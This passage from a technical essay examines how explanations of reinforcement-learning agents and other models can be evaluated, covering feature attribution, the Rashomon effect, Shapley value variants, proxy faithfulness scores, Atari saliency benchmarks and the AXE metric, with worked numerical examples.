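| Left or right with equal chance | 3 steps | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Left or right with equal chance | 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | None | 0.00137 | 0.00015 | −0.00122 |
| Always right | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

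The row for the walker that goes right 90% of the time uses Doyle and Snell's formula for a walk with drift. If the walker steps right with probability $p$ and left with probability $q = 1-p$, its chance of reaching the exit at $N$ is

$$\frac{(q/p)^x - 1}{(q/p)^N - 1},$$

and its risk is whatever remains. The walker that always steps right and never slips has no risk from position 1 onwards. An explanation that warned it away from the left would describe a danger that this walker never faces. The one exception is at position 1, where moving it a step to the left would put it straight into the fall.

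No policy on this line can make the risk at 4 higher than the risk at 3, because a walker at 4 has to pass through 3 before it can fall. In this world, the policy determines whether the risk changes from 3 to 4 and by how much, but the layout fixes the sign of any change. Other layouts don't necessarily fix the sign.

Whether a state counts as dangerous can also depend on the policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* uses a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, one goal close to those edges and another far from them. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21, and a state counts as unsafe if its risk exceeds 0.13. Under the policy that minimises risk, 11 states are unsafe. Under the policy that maximises return, 13 are unsafe, because the risk in two more squares rises above 0.13 even though the squares themselves are unchanged. Average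 return rises only slightly, from 0.442 to 0.46.

The same paper proves that risk is a kind of value function. If the agent receives a signal of 1 when it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected sum of these signals is its probability of failure. This holds only without discounting. A walker that always steps left is certain to fall, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected sum from position 3 is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. A discounted value therefore understates the probability of failures that are several steps away.

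A search for danger checks whether a fall can happen within a given number of steps, which is different from the walker's eventual risk. From position 3, a search three steps deep finds the fall, while a search two steps deep correctly finds none, even though the eventual risk is 0.7. Davoodi and Komeili's procedure, which fits a linear model to the risk labels of the states within reach, would return no direction at depth 2. At depth 3 it would return a slope of −0.107, which is close to the true −0.1 only by luck, since the slope at depth 7 is −0.045.

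SVERL's outcome score would miss the direction. The random walker doesn't use its position, so hiding the position from it changes nothing, and $x$ gets a score of 0 if the outcome is risk. Yet moving the walker one step to the right lowers its risk by 0.1. Both answers are correct because the walker's risk depends on its position but not on whether it can observe that position.

### What a log leaves open

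So far the rules of the walk have been known. Suppose instead that an analyst has only a log of many runs, and that the log contains a second feature, $y$, which always equals $x$ but has no effect on anything. Two formulas fit the risks in this log perfectly:

$$1 - 0.1x \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.05x - 0.15y.$$

The second formula reduces to the first wherever $y = x$, but raising $x$ lowers the risk in the first and increases it in the second. More runs would not help, because every new entry would also have $y = x$. Any formula $1 + ax + by$ with $a + b = -0.1$ fits the log equally well, so the log doesn't determine the size or sign of the weight on $x$.

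Fitting software will still return one answer. If it breaks ties by choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares, it will give each feature a weight of −0.05. The sign for $x$ is then correct, but only because of the tie-breaking rule, which also gives half the credit to a feature that has no effect.

The log does show how the risk changes when both features change together. In both formulas, raising each feature by 1 lowers the risk by 0.1. The formulas differ only when $x$ and $y$ change by different amounts, so it matters what $y$ is. If $y$ is the same position measured from a different landmark, no state with $x = 4$ and $y = 3$ can exist, and there is no fact about how changing $x$ alone would affect the risk. If $y$ is the reading of a second sensor, someone could hold that reading at 3 and start the walker at position 4. The first formula predicts a risk of 0.6 there, and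 the second predicts 0.75. Two hundred runs would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

Real features rarely match exactly, and a few entries where they differ can be enough to identify the sign. But the estimated sign then depends on those entries, and a few chance falls among them can reverse it.

Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) credits the idea to Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that when many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. Breiman suggested combining them into an ensemble, but many different ensembles may fit well too, so the problem may remain. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) describes the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error stays within a chosen tolerance. Finding the whole set is intractable except for linear models with squared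 error. The walk is one of these tractable cases, and its Rashomon set still contains both signs.

Comparing several well-fitting models can at least show that a sign is in doubt. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) recommends this check because, in simulated data, explanations tended to be more accurate when equally good models agreed on them. Agreement can still mislead, because a hundred models that all broke ties the same way would agree that $y$ matters as much as $x$.

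### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Suppose the analyst adopts the second formula, and someone asks what it does with $x$. The faithful answer is that each extra unit of $x$ adds 0.05 to the output. This describes the formula exactly, but it is wrong as advice to the walker. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate two kinds of ground truth. The first concerns the process that generated the data and the features responsible for the result, and the second concerns the model and the features that influence its output, even if it relies on a spurious correlation. They evaluate explanations against the model, and say that most evaluation frameworks do the same.

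Readers often want to learn about the world from an explanation of a model. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One study, for example, took SHAP scores to show which smartphone features customers prefer. A doctor may read the claim that a patient's rising heart rate increases the risk of death in the same way, because the doctor wants to know about the patient.

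Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, connect this choice to the way Shapley values handle missing features. The interventional approach ignores the known features when it fills the gaps, and the conditional approach takes them into account. Take the walker at position 3 and suppose that positions 1 to 9 are equally common in the log, so that the average risk is 0.5. Each method has to divide the difference of 0.2 between $x$ and $y$:

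| Method | Formula | Score for $x$ | Score for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $1 - 0.1x$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Interventional | $1 + 0.05x - 0.15y$ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | Either | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The interventional scores reflect the formula, including its mistakes. The conditional scores are the same for both formulas, so they are a stable summary of the log, but they assign credit to a feature that has no effect.

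Chen and colleagues observed the same thing in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model uses. This can be useful, for instance, for checking whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers removed.

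*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the right choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Its first example uses a model trained to predict whether borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by their Shapley values, and the top features were set one after another to their average. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The second example uses real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40.

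Neither experiment tests whether changing a feature raises or lowers actual risk. The loan experiment measured the model's prediction, and an applicant who changes a feature to improve that prediction may be no more likely to repay. The gene experiment does have a known answer about the data, but it concerns which genes matter, and the ranking ignores whether their effect is positive or negative. Spreading credit over correlated genes also helps to draw up a list for further tests, where a few false leads do little harm. But a doctor deciding whether to raise or lower a patient's blood pressure can't use a score that may result from blood pressure's correlation with something else.

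Researchers still disagree about which approach should be the default, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing risk, because interventional values test the model at points that never occur in the data. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach, because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Each objection seems to identify a real fault in the other method. But if the model has learned the second formula, no rule for filling gaps will recover the effect of $x$, because the information isn't in the model or in the log.

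Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that even an optimal model may use suppressor variables, which have no connection with the result. A counterfactual for such a model may therefore recommend changing a variable that cannot affect the real-world result, even though the change would alter the model's output as predicted.

### Agents that behave alike

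A complete record of an agent's behaviour can leave its policy as uncertain as the log left the two formulas. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the random seed. A single run can't show that two policies are the same, because chance affects where each run goes. Gross and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and every transition from it, and kept the policies whose complete behaviour was identical for the task. Some of these policies had different rankings of feature importance.

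A difference in rankings could in principle come from the gradient-based method that Gross and colleagues used to measure importance. However, they also changed the environment after training and found that combining the policies could be more robust than relying on any one of them. Identical policies would have gained nothing from being combined, so some of the hidden differences must have affected behaviour in the new conditions.

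How a feature affects risk also depends on which feature the policy reads. Two walkers on the line both step left below position 5 and right from position 5 onwards, but one reads its position from $x$ and the other from $y$. As long as $x$ and $y$ match, the walkers behave identically, and both are certain to fall from position 3. If we move both to position 6 but leave $y$ at 3, and $y$ stays three behind from then on, the walker that reads $x$ turns right and reaches the exit, while the one that reads $y$ still turns left and falls. Raising $x$ alone by 3 therefore lowers the first walker's risk from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1, even though the environment and the log are the same for both. Anyone who can query the policy can tell which walker it is by giving it an $x$ of 6 and a $y$ of 3.

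## What do scores computed from the agent's own outputs show?

Feeding each walker an $x$ of 6 and a $y$ of 3 showed which feature its policy read. Proxy scores extend this idea to any agent and any explanation. A researcher alters the input, records how the output changes, and compares the change with what the explanation implies. This requires no ground truth, simulator or human judges. Most of these scores share a principle described by Zhou and Shah (2022) in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the output. But each of these tests lets some wrong explanations pass, and scores built on the same principle often disagree about which explanation is better.

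### Removing and restoring features

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the probability that a vehicle brakes in situation $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation names as important. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}).$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the situation with the features in $R$ removed, usually by deleting them or setting them to a neutral value such as zero, and $x^R$ is the situation with only those features left. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the output should drop sharply without the features that mattered. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because those features alone should keep the output near its original level.

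Comprehensiveness measures whether the agent needed a feature, and sufficiency measures whether the feature was enough. Suppose the vehicle brakes if its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, and at the moment both do. It ignores the road temperature, and $f$ is 1 when it brakes and 0 when it doesn't. An explanation that names only the camera has a comprehensiveness of 0, because the radar still triggers the brakes. An explanation that names only the temperature also gets 0. Their sufficiency scores differ, because the camera gets a perfect 0 and the temperature gets 1. If the vehicle instead braked only when both sensors reported an obstacle, the camera's comprehensiveness would be 1, the best possible, and its sufficiency would also be 1, the worst possible.

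An attribution ranks all the features, so there is no single set $R$ to remove. Researchers therefore remove the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and plot the output as a deletion curve. The average fall along the curve is

$$\kappa(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_e^{(l)})\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the number of features and $\tilde{x}_e^{(l)}$ is the situation without the $l$ features that explanation $e$ ranks highest. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output should recover early, which makes the area under the curve large.

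It isn't hard to construct wrong explanations that do well on all of these scores. Suppose the vehicle's inputs include a status flag that has read 1 in every state the agent has met. Setting it to 0 may make the network do something arbitrary, such as release the brakes. An explanation that names the flag then gets the maximum comprehensiveness score and a steep deletion curve. But the flag never changes, so it can't explain why the vehicle is braking now and wasn't a minute ago. For sufficiency and insertion, suppose the network brakes whenever all its readings are blank. The temperature alone then seems enough to keep it braking, and an insertion curve can be high from the start however the inputs are ranked.

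Infidelity also uses the size of each attribution. It treats the attribution as a forecast of how much the output will fall:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, $\phi$ is the attribution, $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in output it predicts, and the inner square brackets contain the actual fall. A lower score is better. For the vehicle that brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle, suppose each change switches off just one sensor. The output never falls, so an attribution of 0 for every feature gets a perfect score, although it implies that neither sensor contributed to the braking. Changes that switch off both sensors would expose the error. The score therefore depends on which changes the researcher includes.

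### Randomisation, stability and agreement

Other checks measure how the explanation changes. In a parameter-randomisation check, a researcher replaces the weights of the network's output layer with random numbers, computes the explanation again, and then does the same with each earlier layer in turn. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned, so failing this check is strong evidence against a method. Passing is only weak evidence in its favour, because a method that produced the correct saliency map shifted ten pixels to the left would highlight the wrong objects, yet its maps would change as much as the correct ones.

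Stability scores compare the explanations of similar situations. *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark for explanations of agents by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), includes one called relative input stability:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \bigr\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x-x')/x \rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the proportional change in the explanation between $x$ and a nearby $x'$, and the denominator is the proportional change in the input, with a small floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ to avoid dividing by zero. The subscript $p$ specifies how to combine the changes in several features into one number. A method that gave the same weights in every situation would score 0, the best possible. A correct explanation may score worse, because it sometimes has to change abruptly. If a lander is about to tip left and then right, its direction of risk should reverse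 within a few steps.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report that their explanations had 82% lower variance across similar states than random attributions. They tested this on Lunar Lander and on Cart Pole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The variance was 0.003 on Cart Pole and 0.023 on Lunar Lander, against 0.076 and 0.074 for random attribution, so the reductions were 96% and 68%. This is an easy comparison to win. The variance of numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 is about 0.083, which is close to the baseline, and a method that always gave every feature the same number would have a variance of zero.

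The low variance also has little to do with the agent's reasons. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues train a second network to predict the next state from the present state and action, and they measure a feature's importance by how strongly that prediction responds to it. The result describes the physics of the cart and pole, so two agents with completely different policies would get the same explanation for the same state and action. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also point out that the explanations match domain knowledge, because the pole's angle comes out as the most important feature on Cart Pole. But an agent that had learned to watch only the cart's position would get this explanation too. A parameter-randomisation check would reveal the problem, since scrambling the policy's weights would leave the explanation of a given state and action unchanged.

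Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed it as one of four scores for image classifiers in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*. The others measured how far an explanation was from estimated Shapley values, how much of the network's internal activity it left out, and how robust it was to hiding parts of the image. Zhang and colleagues concede that explanations shared by several methods are not always true of the network. For example, methods that all hide pixels by painting them black could all credit the same pixels only because the network reacts oddly to black patches.

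### Saliency maps for four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, were the first to compare the faithfulness of several saliency methods on reinforcement learning agents, as far as they knew. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and scored five methods on 1,000 states from each game. All five alter parts of the screen and record the effect:

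- Occlusion sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a single colour and measures how far the value of the chosen action falls.
- Noise sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times over and gives each pixel credit for the outputs obtained while it was visible.
- LIME makes its altered copies by deleting different combinations of screen segments.
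- SARFA, designed for agents, looks for patches that affect the chosen action specifically and discounts those that mostly affect the other actions.

In the parameter-randomisation check, noise sensitivity stood out because its maps depended little on the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues tried two repairs. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference, but measuring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes in all the actions, greatly increased the maps' dependence on the output layer. The check therefore helped to locate the fault as well as detect it. It probably also gave a false alarm about LIME, whose maps looked suspiciously constant on one measure of similarity, most likely because the borders between LIME's segments stay in the same place whatever the network has learned.

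The main test used insertion curves. The screen starts fully hidden, and each step uncovers 84 pixels (about 1.2%). The score is the area under the curve of the agent's output for its original action. The researchers left out deletion because they felt it was too similar to the way these methods make their maps.

These agents don't output probabilities. They output action values, which combine two things: how good the situation is, and how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Huber and colleagues therefore scored each map twice. They used the action value itself to measure the estimate of the situation, and the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, to measure the preference for the action. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise, which made four scores per game. This table gives the best method for each, with the result for a random map in brackets:

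| Game | State value, black | State value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Noise sensitivity 0.38 (0.40) |
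| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

No method did well throughout. In two of the sixteen comparisons, random maps had a higher average score than every real method. The differences were only 0.02, while scores varied by more than 1 from state to state, so it is safer to call these ties. But even a tie with a random map is a poor result for a method that is supposed to show what the agent attends to.

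Changing the colour of the patches used to make the maps changed the ranking. With grey patches instead of black ones, occlusion sensitivity's score for Pac-Man's state value rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when tested with noise, the highest result in that test. Its scores when tested with black fell to about the level of a random map. The agent was the same, so much of the score reflected how well the patches used to make a map matched those used to test it. Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps show how sensitive an agent is to one particular kind of alteration, and that researchers must decide which kind is meaningful for their purpose.

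Measuring state value and advantage separately proved useful. SARFA did best on advantage in three of the four games when pixels were hidden with black. In the examples that Huber and colleagues inspected, it never highlighted the points total on the screen, while all the other methods regularly did. The points total is good evidence of how well the game is going, so it can affect the agent's estimate of the state's value without affecting which way it moves. With a single score for "importance", SARFA's omission would have counted as either a fault or a success, depending on which output the researcher measured.

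Huber and colleagues also chose the methods' settings by their insertion scores. They tried 4,918 combinations on a sample of ten states and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. This probably gives the methods an advantage over random maps, which had no settings to tune. It also makes the methods' failures stronger evidence against them, because even a search for settings that worked on all four versions of the score found none.

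### One agent, two opposite verdicts

Xiong and colleagues extended this kind of test to agents whose inputs are lists of numbers. Four of the six games in their benchmark have such inputs, ranging from four features in Cart Pole to 520 in a commercial basketball game. The other two use images. The benchmark includes seven explanation methods for numerical inputs, among them the team's own method, TabularSHAP. It trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent's actions and then computes Shapley values for the trees.

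The benchmark measures faithfulness in two ways. The masking scores measure how often the agent still chooses the same action after features are set to zero. This should happen rarely when the important features are set to zero and often when the unimportant ones are. The noise scores measure the average change in the output, $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$, after a little random noise is added to the features. This change, called the prediction gap, should be large for important features and small for unimportant ones. Each of the four scores is the area under a curve that plots the measurement against the number of altered features.

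TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight masking comparisons on numerical inputs, but in only one of the eight noise comparisons. On Cart Pole, the two kinds of score contradict each other:

| Method | Same action, important features masked (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant features masked (higher is better) | Prediction gap, important features (higher is better) | Prediction gap, unimportant features (lower is better) |
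|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP gets excellent masking scores, while LIME's suggest that it ranks features in reverse order of importance, because masking the features it calls important changes fewer actions than masking the others. The noise scores suggest the opposite, that LIME is good and TabularSHAP's ranking is reversed.

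Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the uncertainty of adding noise, which they consider poorly grounded in theory. The details of the scores suggest other explanations. TabularSHAP's trees learn only which action the agent takes. The masking scores also count only actions, but the noise scores measure the size of the network's output, which the trees are not trained on. The two methods also change the features differently. In Cart Pole, zero means a centred cart or a perfectly upright pole, so setting a feature to zero moves the agent to a specific, safe-looking state, while a little noise keeps it near where it was. Both results may be correct, because the two kinds of score measure different things.

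Some of the scoring is also lenient. When a method gives a feature a large negative value, it isn't obvious whether that feature counts as important. Xiong and colleagues computed every score under both definitions and used the better result. In Flappy Bird, the agent's most common action is to do nothing, which it chooses about ten times as often as flapping, so an agent with most of its features masked may do nothing by default.

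The most persuasive evidence for TabularSHAP came from outside the benchmark. In a fighting game, computer-controlled characters kept attacking twice before a special move, although an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP indicated that the special move was marked as unavailable after the first attack. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and after they corrected it, the characters learned the expert sequence. This is only one case, but it tested a specific, falsifiable claim about why the agent acted as it did.

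### Why the scores conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Their proof is an example with four features that are either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They then score three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as the set $R$:

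| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one score. The top row matches the four individual falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1, so the top row comes last on sufficiency. Any two of the scores rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The function is not strange, since switching a feature on never lowers the output. Every number is exact, so more data or more careful measurement would not remove the conflict.

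Shanklin and colleagues explain this by splitting a score into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the researcher sets beside the original. The assessment is the rule for judging the output on each comparison. The aggregation combines these judgements into one number, usually by averaging. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, f) = \underset{\omega \sim \nu}{\mathcal{A}}\,\bigl[\ell(\omega; f)\bigr],$$

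where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\omega$ is one of them, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They rewrite eight published scores in this form. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve, for instance, have the same assessment, the fall in the output, but the deletion curve includes more comparisons. On Cart Pole, the masking and noise scores differ in both the comparisons (zeros or small changes) and the assessment (the choice of action or the size of the output).

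Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores conflict because an explanation's claim is incomplete. A list of important features could mean that the features were necessary for the agent's output or that they were sufficient for it. An attribution could be read as a set of predicted changes, a ranking, or only a way to choose the top few features. Each score tests one way of completing the claim. If that is right, finding the most accurate score won't settle the conflicts, because the scores measure different things. Their analysis covers scores that query a fixed model, not tests that retrain the model without certain features.

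### Inputs the agent has never met

Nearly all these scores rely on the agent's outputs for altered inputs, many of which are out-of-distribution, such as a game screen with 90% of its pixels replaced by noise. Huber and colleagues found that some of their agents gave strongly negative values to the fully hidden screen, which is why some of the areas under their curves are negative.

Smaller changes are more realistic, but they may reveal nothing. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with four clusters of points centred at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$. The model outputs 1 if $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so only $X_1$ matters. At the point (2, 2), adding a little noise to $X_1$ never moves the point across the boundary at zero. The prediction gap is then 0 for both $X_1$ and the irrelevant $X_2$, so the score is the same for a right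 explanation and a wrong one. Enough noise makes the gap larger for $X_1$ than for $X_2$, but it also moves many of the altered points to where there are no data. To choose a suitable amount of noise, a researcher would already need some idea of the right answer.

Rawal and colleagues add that the way such scores are defined can favour a particular explanation method. Many of the scores measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on artificial points around the original. A method that finds the explanation with the smallest error on those points will get the best score by definition. If the points are made by adding normally distributed noise and the errors are squared, this method is a form of LIME, and it becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. If the points mix the original's feature values with average ones, and carry suitable weights, it is SHAP. A high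 score may therefore mean only that the method and the score use the same artificial points, which fits what happened when Huber and colleagues changed black patches to grey.

### Explanations built to win

Zhou and Shah reason that if a score really measures quality, researchers could skip the existing methods and search directly for the explanation with the highest score. They tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target, both averaged over the whole curve. The average review sentence has 19 words, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, far too many to try. But both scores are sums over steps, so partial rankings can be scored too. The search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, extends each by one word, and repeats until it has ranked every word.

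| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search did best on both scores and took slightly less time than LIME. Zhou and Shah didn't need to search for two other scores, because a method that defines a word's importance as the effect of removing only that word is provably the best possible on both. One of these scores counts how often removing the top-ranked word changes the classification, and the other is the rank correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing each word separately. On a further score, which checks whether the output rises steadily as words are added back, random explanations did better than every method, so Zhou and Shah concluded that the score is fundamentally flawed.

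Zhou and Shah looked for signs that optimising explanations for a score had made it a worse measure, and found few for the model they tested. The explanations from the search also came first on a score they had not targeted, the share of words that must be removed before the classification changes. They kept their lead on comprehensiveness and sufficiency after random changes to the ranking, although their comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods. On texts with planted answers, they did about as well as existing methods.

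But the experiment also shows that a high score proves little. The score is calculated from the explanation, the input and the model's outputs, so the explanation method has access to everything that determines its grade. When researchers grade a model's predictions, by contrast, they use labels withheld from the model. Zhou and Shah also point out that anyone can make an explanation method win by scoring every explanation on its distance from that method's own. They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by whether they lead to a measurable practical benefit, such as correcting the fighting game's programming error.

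### AXE, a score without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which never queries the model on artificial inputs. It follows three principles. A score should not favour the same explanation for every data point (local contextualisation) or for every model (model relativism). It also should not depend on how the model behaves outside the manifold, the region where real data lie (on-manifold evaluation).

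The method starts with a data set and the model's yes-or-no prediction for every point in it. To grade the explanation of one point:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ points in the data that are closest to the one being explained.
3. Predict the model's output for the point from the model's outputs for these neighbours.
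4. Check whether the prediction is right.

An explanation's AXE score is the share of points whose output is predicted correctly from points with similar values of the features it names. At (2, 2) in the example with four clusters, nearly all points with a similar $X_1$ have an output of 1, which is the correct prediction. Points with a similar $X_2$ are split evenly between 0 and 1. AXE therefore scores the explanation that names $X_1$ near 1 and the one that names $X_2$ near 0.5, for a wide range of $k$.

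The main test used models built to hide their reliance on a protected feature, such as race or sex. These models behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so those methods wrongly attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three data sets on credit and criminal justice, then checked whether explanations naming the protected feature scored better than those naming the harmless one. With AXE, they did for all ten models, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the misleading explanations. The prediction gap for important features failed this test for three of the ten models, and the gap for unimportant features failed for seven. This is strong evidence that scores based on artificial inputs can fail in the same way as the explanation methods they are used to evaluate.

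However, AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it. For example, the two walkers behaved identically in the log because $x$ always equalled $y$, although one read its position from $x$ and the other from $y$. Finding neighbours by $x$ or by $y$ gives the same points, so for either walker AXE gives "it used $x$" and "it used $y$" the same score. Only an input where $x$ differs from $y$ could distinguish the walkers, and the principle of on-manifold evaluation excludes such inputs. The deceptive models would also have been much harder to expose if the harmless feature had closely tracked the protected one.

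The score also depends on how varied the outputs are. If an agent takes the same action in every state, like the one that always goes north, the neighbours always predict its action correctly and every explanation scores a perfect 1. The effect is milder on one of the crime data sets, where explanations that named unrelated features scored about 0.79, slightly above the misleading ones. AXE also ignores the signs in an attribution, so it can't test a claim about the direction of a feature's effect. Rawal and colleagues designed it for tables of data and yes-or-no outputs. An agent with many actions would need an adapted version, and the data would have to come from states that the agent's own policy reaches.

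### Choosing a score for a stated use

The scores can still be useful despite these conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a particular use can justify a particular score, and they work through one case in detail. Lenders in the United States must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice settles part of this procedure, the choice of reference applicant. The reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short. One of the official examples makes a similar comparison.

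The purpose does not settle how to treat features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the other two features would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

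By the same reasoning, scores for an agent are better when their altered inputs could actually occur. An engineer may want to know which sensor failure would stop a vehicle from braking. If a failed sensor sends a zero, replacing readings with zeros and measuring comprehensiveness shows this. Even the status flag that has always read 1 would be a correct answer, because the vehicle would stop braking if the flag failed.

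However, these scores cannot test a direction of risk, whichever altered inputs are used, because they measure only the agent's outputs and not what happens next in the environment. For the walker that steps left or right at random, they would all give position no importance, as SVERL's outcome score did.

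## Can feature scores tell which way an outcome will move?

A positive SHAP value means that a feature's present value has raised the prediction compared with some baseline. It doesn't follow that a higher value would raise it further. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) describes SHAP values as directional because positive ones "increase the prediction" and negative ones decrease it. This is true of the feature's present value, but it is easy to misread as meaning that raising the feature will raise the outcome.

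Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a lane four metres wide, and that its risk of being hit when it stands $x$ metres from the near kerb is

$$f(x) = \frac{x(4-x)}{4}.$$

The risk is 0 at both kerbs and highest in the middle. The baseline is the near kerb, $x = 0$. Position is the only feature, so any method whose scores add up to the change from the baseline must assign the whole change to position. The score at $x = 3$ is therefore +0.75, but moving on to $x = 3.2$ lowers the risk from 0.75 to 0.64.

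The gradient is right in this case, because the slope at $x$ is $1 - x/2$, which is −0.5 at $x = 3$. But the slope is +0.5 at $x = 1$, even though moving the robot from there to $x = 3.5$ would lower its risk from 0.75 to 0.4375.

| Quantity | At $x = 1$ | At $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution relative to $x = 0$ | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Contribution relative to $x = 2$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slope | +0.5 | −0.5 |
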